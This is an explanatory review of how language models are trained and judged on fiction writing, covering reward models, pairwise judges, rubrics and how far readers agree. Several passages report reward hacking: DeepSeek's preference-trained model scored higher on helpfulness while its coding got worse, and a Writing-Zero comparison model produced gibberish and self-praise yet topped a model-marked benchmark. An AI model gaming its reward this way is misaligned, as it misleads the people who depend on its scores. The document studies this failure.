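Tests also need maintenance. A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking". Finding faults later is expensive too. In OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, engineers reviewed each task at least six times. If each review took only an hour, the audit took at least 828 hours, slightly more than Sun and colleagues spent on their entire benchmark. At $60 an hour, the reviews cost at least $360 per task, more than some new tasks cost.

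A task can also become too easy to be useful while its tests still work. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that a developer might discard a task when the pass rate reaches around 70%. If a developer discards a $2,000 task after one run of 64 attempts, each check will have cost about $31, three times as much as the $10 grader.

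## Why can a program check code and mathematics but not a short story?

A complex software task can cost $20,000, but spending that much would not buy a program that can tell a good short story from a dull one. A program can check a piece of work only if someone can write down the standard before seeing the work, a computer can apply that standard, and the people who want the work agree that meeting it counts as success.

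A sorting function meets all three. Its output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order, so [3, 1, 2, 1] should become [1, 1, 2, 3]. A program can check this by comparing neighbouring items and counting how often each one appears, without knowing how the function works. People who ask for a sorting function want exactly that output. If they also want the function to be fast, they can add a time limit.

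A program can also check an answer to an equation. In the fraction problem from Lightman and colleagues, the numerator x has to satisfy x / (3x − 7) = 2/5. If a model answers 14, a program can work out that 14 / (42 − 7) = 14/35 = 2/5. It doesn't need a reference answer, because it can test the model's answer against the equation.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a spectrum of tasks, with mathematics and code at one end, questions with less structured answers in the middle, and creative writing at the other end. It quotes a Chinese saying that there is no absolute first place in the literary arts.

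### Six harder cases

Most work has some qualities that a program can check and others that it can't.

| Work | A program can check | A program cannot reliably check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in prose | The calculations | Whether the argument is complete | A procedure |
| Readable code | Layout, length of functions | Whether a colleague can follow it | Agreement that the rules amount to success |
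| User interface | Whether the buttons work | Whether people find it easy to use | A procedure that needs no people |
| Sonnet | Number of lines, metre, rhyme | Whether it is a good poem | Agreement that the rules amount to success |
| Joke | Length, use of a required word | Whether it is funny | A standard for the text, and a procedure |
| Short story | Length, spelling | Whether it is worth reading | All three |

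Mathematicians broadly agree that every claim in a proof must follow from earlier claims or known results. A prose proof is hard for a program to read, but translating it into Lean removes that difficulty. As models get better at translation, programs will be able to check more of these proofs, but better software would not settle the other cases so easily.

To keep its code readable, a company might limit functions to 40 lines and require a comment above each one. A program can enforce both rules. But a programmer could comply by splitting one clear 60-line function into two tangled ones, each with the comment "does the next part", and few people would call the result more readable.

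An interface can have a precise standard that most people would accept, such as nine in ten first-time visitors booking a ticket within two minutes. But checking whether the interface meets that standard requires human visitors, because a program can click every button without detecting that people overlook the one they need.

With a pronouncing dictionary, a program can check a sonnet's metre and rhyme, though not perfectly. A checker with a modern dictionary would reject Shakespeare's Sonnet 116, which rhymes "come" with "doom" and "proved" with "loved". A looser rhyme rule would fix this error, but the checker would still accept a dull sonnet if its metre and rhyme were correct.

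The obvious standard for a joke is whether people laugh, which is a fact about the audience, not the text. The same joke can amuse one audience but not another, and it usually fails with people who have heard it before.

*Art or Artifice?* (2023) came close to providing a written standard for short stories. Eight writers and teachers of writing proposed ways to measure creativity, which the researchers turned into 14 yes-or-no tests modelled on the Torrance tests, a psychological assessment of creative thinking. One test is whether the ending feels "natural and earned, as opposed to arbitrary or abrupt". Ten other experts then applied the tests to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 that AI models had written from the same plots.

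The *New Yorker* stories passed the tests 84.7% of the time, while stories from the three models, all from 2023 or earlier, passed between 8.7% and 30.0% of the time. But there was no test that every published story passed, and on character development the experts said yes only 61.1% of the time. A story can evidently be good without passing a particular test, so the researchers recommend counting how many of the tests it passes. The tests also don't meet the second condition, because a reader has to judge whether an ending feels earned.

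Whether a program can check a piece of work therefore depends more on the property being checked than on the field. A program can check a story's spelling but not the clarity of code. How much people agree also depends on the property. In *Narrative-UFET* (2026), two annotators rated each of two sets of short narratives. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 and 0.84 for grammar, but 0.74 and 0.45 for creativity.

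### What would count as a step in a story?

Ana's slip, 20 − 12 = 6, is wrong whatever follows it, but a sentence in a story isn't true or false in this way. "The lighthouse keeper had not slept for three days" can't be false, because the lighthouse keeper doesn't exist. It can contradict another sentence in the story, but writers sometimes do this on purpose, for example when the narrator is a liar.

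Suppose a story opens like this:

"I turned forty last week, and my older brother is nine."

The first line looks like a mistake. A program that checked for consistency would flag it, and a grader who stopped at the first mistake would read no further. The narrator spends the next several pages clearing out her parents' house and arguing with her sister about the piano. In the last scene the sisters visit their brother's grave, and the dates on the stone are nine years apart. The family has never stopped giving his age in the present tense, so the first line was accurate in the only way the narrator cares about. If the brother had turned up on the last page as a grown man, the same line would have been a mistake.

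A developer could estimate the opening line's worth from eight rollouts, but someone would still have to judge the eight stories. If none of them used the grave, they might all be poor and the line would get a low label, like the correct first step in the problem about coloured balls. A mathematician could see that the step was right by reading it, but nobody could judge the opening line without imagining an ending for it.

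The training data for *StoryAlign* contains a real example of this problem. To make pairs of better and worse stories, the researchers had a model rewrite human stories under tight constraints, such as changing only the ending, and labelled the rewritten version as worse. When only the ending changes, both stories have the same opening, so if every sentence inherited its story's label, that opening would be labelled good in one copy and bad in the other.

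A theorem can have many proofs, but they all reach the same conclusion, and the proof checker Lean can verify each step. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *LitBench* that writers can produce different but equally valid stories from the same prompt. A story about a brother's death could begin at his grave, or his sister could narrate it. A reference list of steps would penalise every version except the one the list's writer had in mind.

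Some researchers use units larger than sentences. For *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three annotators marked the stages of each story using Tzvetan Todorov's theory that narratives move from one stable situation, through a disruption, to another stable situation. They then rated qualities such as whether the story was logical. The reliability of their averaged ratings ranged from 0.36 to 0.67, where 1 would be perfect.

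*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) evaluates stories one segment at a time. The model receives character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next, and a judge compares two continuations. The outline gives the judge something definite to check them against, but it also means someone other than the model has already done much of the planning. A judge could appreciate the line about the brother only if the outline gave away the ending.

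### How far do readers agree?

The third condition depends on whether readers want the same things, and several studies have measured this. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 readers from postgraduate creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compare excerpts of up to 450 words, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, each imitating a well-known author. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each choose one extract from each of 100 pairs of 150-word extracts, with three people judging every pair. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories, with both stories in a pair written from the same prompt.

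The table gives Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic.

| Readers | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten experts (*Art or Artifice?*) | 14 tests of creativity | 0.27 to 0.66, average 0.41 |
| 28 trained writers (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Writing quality of excerpts | 0.41 |
| 516 general readers (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Writing quality of the same kind of excerpts | 0.08 |
| 60 hired readers (Chung and colleagues) | Preference between extracts | Average 0.14 |
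| Seven undergraduates (*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*) | Closely matched stories | 0.07 |

Experts agree moderately about the quality of short stories, and other readers hardly agree at all. The undergraduates agreed on 53.8% of comparisons, when chance alone would have produced 50%. For comparison, mathematicians deciding whether a solution was acceptable reached an agreement score of 0.77.

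How much readers agree also depends on how much the stories differ in quality. The criteria the undergraduates used had earlier produced agreement of about 0.72 on stories whose quality varied widely. People can apparently tell a good story from a bad one much more consistently than they can choose between two competent ones. In *Art or Artifice?*, the experts' counts of how many tests each story passed had a correlation of 0.69, but that figure may be high because the set mixed *New Yorker* fiction with much weaker AI stories. This is a problem for training, which compares several attempts by one model at the same prompt. Once the model writes competently, those attempts are likely to be close in quality, and readers agree least about such stories.

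Experts and general readers can also prefer opposite things. When the AI models were given only instructions and examples, Chakrabarty's trained writers preferred the human excerpts and the general readers preferred the AI ones for writing quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which seems to draw on the same judgements, reports that by majority vote experts chose the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons and general readers in about 44%. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a similar result for poetry, where non-experts rated GPT-3.5's poems above those of canonical poets for rhythm and beauty.

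The experts and general readers disagreed less after the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI excerpts for quality, and the gap between their majority votes fell from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The earlier AI excerpts had contained more clichés, which seem to have put off the experts more than the general readers.

### Is taste a specification that nobody has written down?

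One might object that readers' tastes follow rules even if nobody can state them. A model could learn these rules from enough examples and apply them to new stories, so the lack of a written standard would not matter.

Fein and colleagues argue that literary tastes converge. They cite the similar reading lists of creative-writing programmes and a 1982 study in which expert writers largely agreed when ranking poetry and prose. In their own data, which consists of pairs of stories from a Reddit forum, they treat the story with more upvotes as the better one. Their best trained models pick that story 78% of the time, so popularity on the forum is partly predictable.

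More readers also make an average rating steadier. In *CLIN* (2026), five annotators rated short Persian literary texts, and their averaged creativity scores had a reliability of 0.489. Reliability here is roughly the correlation to expect between the averages of two such groups. If one reader's ratings have reliability r, the average of k readers has

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With R = 0.489 and k = 5, r is about 0.16. The formula then implies that 47 readers would be enough to raise the reliability to 0.9.

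Even when the average of many readers' judgments is steady, it may not reflect a standard that any of them holds. If half of all readers preferred spare prose and the other half preferred ornate prose, they would split evenly when asked to choose between a spare story and an ornate one. Asking a million more readers would only make the tie more certain, although no individual thinks the stories are equally good.

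Real ties are harder to interpret. The forum post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reports that readers of a *New York Times* quiz split 50/50 between a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* and a version by Claude Opus 4.5. The readers may have had firm and opposite tastes, or no strong preference and picked almost at random. The objection is much stronger if disagreement is mostly random, because averaging removes random noise.

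To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at individual readers. Among the seven undergraduates, one chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in only 36.7%. A reader choosing at random across 60 pairs would almost never reach 80%. Readers also differed in which qualities best predicted their overall choices. This suggests real differences in taste, although the study had only seven readers and made them choose even when they had no preference.

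Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modelled the preferences of 101 readers from five earlier studies, using 17 measurable features of the texts. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich sentences, and the other, mostly experts, to themes, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotion. Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. But the lay readers and the experts had mostly read different stories, so some of the difference may come from the texts.

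Chung and colleagues compared personal and collective taste more directly. A model trained on one reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, while a model of the majority's choices reached 67.7%. Personal standards would produce such a gap, but this one is weak evidence for them because of how the models were scored. The researchers tested each personal model on only ten pairs after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best score. Someone who guessed all ten pairs by tossing a coin, did this ten times and kept the best result would average about 74%. Successive rounds of training are less independent than coin tosses, so luck probably raised the personal models' scores by less than it would in the coin-toss example. It would still have helped them far more than the collective model, which was tested on about 200 pairs.

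The way researchers build datasets can also make taste look more uniform than it is. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses pairs of texts that other researchers had matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length, so the remaining differences are mostly matters of taste. Those researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three trained evaluators agreed on a preference and the scores were at least one point apart. A model can do well on such pairs without learning anything about the ones that divided readers. Upvotes have a similar limitation, since they don't record how many people read a story and disliked it. Fein and colleagues had their model rank 64 new AI stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked crowdworkers to compare the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked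 41%.

The objection is probably right about qualities that readers agree on, such as fluency, and about stories that nearly everyone finds dull. When readers still disagree after the noise averages out, more data can show what each group likes but not which group a story should please. The developer decides that by choosing the annotators. Li and colleagues, who used professional screenwriters, acknowledge that their reward model reflects the preferences of the people who trained it.

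## What is used in place of a check when models are trained to write fiction?

When no program can check a story, a developer can ask people which of two stories they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. The model gives each story a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a prediction:

P(a reader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

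If text A scores 2 and text B scores 1, the predicted chance that a reader prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *RLMR* to train a reward model for writing on 200,000 pairs of texts that people had compared. The loss for each pair is −log of the probability that the formula gave to the reader's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the reader chose A and 1.31 if B.

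Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so a score measures only how a story would probably fare against another one, not how good it is. The formula also puts every text on a single scale. When tastes differ, most readers may prefer A to B, most may prefer B to C, and most may prefer C to A, and no three scores can reproduce that pattern.

### Why DeepSeek used preference rewards for only 400 steps

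The DeepSeek team trained DeepSeek-R1 using programs to score mathematics, code and logic, and reward models to score general requests, which include writing. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. The helpfulness model was trained on preferences from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, which compared about 66,000 pairs of answers. The team had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the order varied, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

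The second reinforcement-learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the team added general requests and preference rewards only for the last 400. They had found that longer training on preference rewards led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. Keeping this training short limits how far a model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but also how much it can learn about writing.

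When Jia and colleagues developed Writing-Zero, a writing model from Alibaba, they also trained a 32-billion-parameter model without such a limit for comparison, using scores from an ordinary preference reward model. Some of its responses soon turned into gibberish. It still scored 8.87, the highest in the study, on WritingBench, a public test that a language model marks. A separate reward model, which agreed closely with human ratings, scored it at 2.83, lower than every other model except the untrained one. The model had also learned to praise its own work, and on average about 22% of the length of its responses explained how well they met the request.

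### Judges that compare two texts

The judge for Writing-Zero reads two texts together, writes criteria that suit the request, criticises both and gives each a mark out of 10. A program can't check a story, but it can check whether the judge gave the higher mark to the text people had preferred, so Jia and colleagues could train the judge itself with a right-or-wrong reward.

To train the writing model, the researchers sampled a group of responses to each request and picked one at random as the reference. Each response received +1 if the judge marked it above the reference and −1 if not. An unusually good or bad reference would give nearly every response the same reward, so they discarded requests with lopsided results. In a group of 16, they would keep a split of 12 to 4 but discard one of 13 to 3.

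The new judge was less accurate than the ordinary reward model, which had learned from far more data. On creative writing, the judge matched human preferences 57.5% of the time and the ordinary model 64.7%. Yet the judge trained the better writing model, which scored 3.84 against 2.83 when both were rated by the reward model that tracked human ratings. Self-praise fell to about 4% of a response's length. As with faulty unit tests, a consistent bias, such as one in favour of self-praise, probably did more harm than scattered mistakes. The researchers also turned judgements into rewards differently for the two writing models, so the judge may not explain all of the improvement.

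People noticed less of a difference between the two methods. The researchers repeated both on a model that had already learned to write from examples, then had people compare the results on 166 requests. The model trained with the pairwise judge won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120. If each of the 46 decided comparisons had been a coin toss, a result at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five. The same model did better against the model before reinforcement learning, with 47 wins and 13 losses.

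Li and colleagues built a similar judge for storytelling in January 2026, using more than 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters had not given reasons for their choices, so the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse each pair twice, once in each order. They kept the roughly 1,400 pairs on which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, and trained the judge to imitate those analyses. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on new ones on which several leading models agreed.

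The finished judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, while a Bradley-Terry model of the same size agreed on 54.1%, barely better than guessing. To test whether the new judge led to better writing, the researchers trained two versions of a 72-billion-parameter storyteller that differed only in the reward model. Human annotators preferred the version trained with the new judge 62.7% of the time. That version also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1% of comparisons and lost in 25.4%, with the rest tied. These results are more about following a supplied outline than inventing a plot.

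### Rubrics

A rubric makes the judge's criteria explicit. One rubric can be used for every story, but a ghost story and a children's story may need different criteria. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model write a rubric for each request. The model proposes 15 to 20 criteria, merges them into five to eight, and describes what a text must do to earn each range of marks. Without merging, separate criteria for "vivid setting" and "strong atmosphere" would reward much the same quality twice.

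The reward is the total mark divided by the maximum. If a rubric has three criteria worth 10, 10 and 16 marks, and a story earns 7, 6 and 12, its reward is 25/36, or about 0.69. The third criterion counts for more only because the model that wrote the rubric divided it into more levels, and the number of levels need not reflect how much a criterion matters in a story.

The writing model sees the rubric before it starts, both in training and in use. On the literature and art part of WritingBench, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 0.64 to 0.84. The same procedure with rubrics written in a single pass reached 0.78. Since the original model received no rubric, part of the trained model's gain over it comes from better instructions.

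Several of the Writing-Zero researchers later chose to write the rubric after seeing the texts. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, first have a judge list the important differences between two responses, then write weighted criteria that address them. For each criterion k, the judge gives a verdict vₖ from −2 (much worse than the reference) to +2 (much better), and a program combines the verdicts using the weights wₖ:

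score = Σₖ wₖvₖ / Σₖ wₖ

If a story has a much better ending than the reference (weight 3, verdict +2), slightly worse dialogue (weight 2, verdict −1) and an equally good setting (weight 1, verdict 0), its score is (6 − 2 + 0) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

On a set of Chinese preference data covering more than 40 kinds of request, this method matched people's choices 82.3% of the time. Rubrics written from the request alone reached 75.5%. A model trained with the method averaged 71.3 on five public benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for one trained with an ordinary reward model. Those benchmarks cover skills such as following instructions and answering factual questions, so they show little about how well the model writes fiction.

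### Checking the constraints separately

Some requirements for a story, such as a word limit or a required last line, can be checked without literary judgement. The Open Rubric System adds a bonus for each requirement met and subtracts the same amount for each one missed. If the amount is 0.5, the story with the better ending falls from 0.67 to 0.17 when it exceeds the word limit. A story that is slightly worse than the reference, with a score of −0.2, rises to 0.3 if it keeps to the limit, which puts it above the story with the better ending.

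A fixed bonus doesn't guarantee this result, because a text with a high enough quality score can still come out ahead after breaking a rule. Liao and colleagues instead calculate a penalty for each group of attempts that is just large enough to put every rule-breaking text below the average:

penalty = (n × h + n × g − S) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of attempts, k is the number that break a rule, h is the highest quality score among those k, S is the sum of all the scores, and g is the chosen minimum distance below the average. Suppose three attempts at a 100-word story score 7, 8 and 4, but the one that scored 8 is 300 words long. With g = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The scores become 7, 4 and 4, with an average of 5, so training makes only the first story more likely. Without the penalty, training would have favoured the overlong story most. If every attempt breaks a rule,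 the formula would divide by zero, and the researchers discard the group.

The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model. Training on quality alone raised its WritingBench score from 6.14 to 7.05, but its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%, and its responses grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens. Training only on the constraints lowered the quality score to 5.73. The calculated penalty improved both results, to 7.93 and 86.7%. A simple average of the two rewards reached 7.13 and 84.0%.

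In human comparisons, the penalty-trained model won 45.5% of the time against the quality-only model and 33.5% against the simple-average model, with ties counted separately. These figures are much lower than the 72.75% win rate in the paper's abstract. The constraint checker was also a language model using a checklist, so it could misjudge even a word count that a short program would get right.

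### Rubric Curriculum RL

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, rely on the idea that recognising a better story is easier than writing one. If a model writes two stories and then chooses between them, the expected gain in quality over a single attempt is

gain = average difference in quality × (judge's accuracy − 0.5)

where the accuracy gives more weight to pairs with larger differences. If the stories always differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model picks the better one 60% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Reinforcement learning can turn this small advantage into better writing by making the chosen kind of story more likely. The advantage disappears if the model's stories become too alike, and becomes negative if training finds a kind of story that the judge overrates.

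The researchers used a frozen copy of the original model, Qwen3-4B, as the judge. For each prompt, the model in training wrote eight stories, and the judge compared every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on a criterion was the share of the other seven that it beat. The first criterion was whether the story followed the prompt. Every 100 steps the researchers added another, such as plot or dialogue, until there were 13. The newest criterion carried half the weight, and the older ones shared the rest. A story that beats five of the others on the newest criterion and averages three wins on the older ones earns 0.5 × 5/7 + 0.5 × 3/7 ≈ 0.57.

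They chose 100 steps based on longer runs that each trained a model on a single criterion. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Changing the target before that point is meant to stop the model from overdoing any one quality.

On FictionBench, a test judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time. The table compares the trained model with versions made without part of the method.

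| How the judge scored stories | All criteria from the start | Criteria added one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Each story by itself | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Stories in pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain on this test came from comparing stories in pairs. Adding the criteria in three random orders gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, so the researchers' planned order, from basic skills to style, was apparently unnecessary. These percentages are also less precise than they look, because the 280 judgements in each run come from only 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times.

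Three people then each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. The paper describes them as native English speakers and professionals who had engaged with creative writing, though they may not have written fiction for a living. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. Their agreement score was 0.55, fairly high for fiction, perhaps because the two models differed clearly in quality.

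The human judges compared the new method only with the original Qwen3-4B, a small model, and not with an ordinary rubric, a larger model or a human writer. On FictionBench, the trained model won only 40.0% of comparisons with an untrained model twice its size and 27.9% with one of 14 billion parameters. On another test, Claude Opus 4.5's judgments showed less improvement than GPT-5.2's. Claude preferred the trained model to the original 59.2% of the time and gave it a slightly lower average mark.

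One of the published examples suggests that training did not stop the model from moralising, although one criterion is that a story should avoid moralising conclusions. In a story about a diplomat on a divided colony, the original model ends by explaining "the true test of diplomacy". The trained model's version has more inventive details, but near the end its heroine still announces the lesson she has learned: "That division is not a failure. It is a choice."

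### Rewarding a plan for predicting the next chapter

The methods above judge a story only once it is complete, so they can't identify which paragraph spoiled it. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, look for a signal earlier in the process. Their model reads information about a published novel up to a certain point and writes a plan for the next chapter. A language model then calculates how predictable the author's real chapter is, with and without the plan. The reward depends on

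improvement = 1 − (perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A perplexity of 20 means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If a plan reduces the perplexity of the real chapter from 20 to 19, the improvement is 5%. No judge has to rate the plan, and the calculation gives the same answer every time. In the paper's comparisons, readers generally preferred the chapters written from the trained model's plans.

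This is probably the closest that fiction comes to a programmatic check, but it treats the author's choice as the right one. Suppose the author reveals in the next chapter that the narrator's brother is dead. A plan that keeps him alive might lead to a better book, but it would make the real chapter harder to predict and so receive little or no reward. The reward is also given for the whole plan, so it doesn't identify which idea helped.

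Motwani and colleagues tried a related bonus that needs no published novel. They rewarded a story if showing it to the model as an example helped the model predict its other stories for the same prompt. The idea is that a well-constructed story should contain patterns that help predict others, while nonsense should not. When they combined this bonus with one for unusual stories, the win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. The bonus for unusual stories seems to have been the main problem, since it lowered the win rate to 60.0% when used alone.

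### How reliable are the judges?

Agreement rates are hard to compare across studies because the stories, the readers and the number of options differ.

| Judge | Whose choice it had to match | Agreement | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model (Li and colleagues) | Screenwriters, two continuations | 54.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (same study) | Same | 60.0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (same study) | Same | 62.0% | 50% |
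| Trained storytelling judge (same study) | Same | 68.3% | 50% |
| GPT-4o (*StoryAlign*) | Human-verified choice among four stories | 66.3% | 25% |
| Reward model trained on stories (same study) | Same | 75.0% | 25% |

The figures from *StoryAlign* may overstate how accurate model judges are. Other language models ranked most of the stories before people verified the results, and people made the choice only when those models strongly disagreed. Even so, several general-purpose reward models did worse than random guessing, and one chose the preferred story only 14.9% of the time. A score that low means the reward model consistently favoured something the annotators did not, and a model trained to write with it as the reward could get steadily worse.

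Existing judges did best when the preferred story was noticeably more fluent, and they tended to favour machine-written stories over human ones. Training on their verdicts could therefore make a model's prose more fluent but less like human fiction. The order of the texts also affects judges' verdicts. When Jia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce training examples, it gave the first text the higher mark about 60% of the time. Their own judge initially favoured the second text, but further training brought it close to an even split.

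Asking a judge to compare two texts in both orders exposes position bias, and asking several times reduces random variation. But taking eight votes raised the Writing-Zero judge's accuracy on creative writing only from 57.5% to 59.2%. Repetition can't correct a consistent bias, such as favoring long texts.

Some gains remain when people with relevant experience read the texts blind, as three professionals did in the Rubric Curriculum RL study and four experts did for Zhao and colleagues. The four experts' average mark rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the 8-billion-parameter one. However, they used the same criteria as the model judges, and literature was only one of six subject areas, which also included finance and law. Their marks are better evidence of competent writing in general than of good fiction.

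These human evaluations compare one model's writing with another's, so they don't show how close the trained models come to professional fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared AI excerpts with human ones, and their expert readers preferred the AI excerpts once the model had been trained on an author's complete works. However, that training used no reward.
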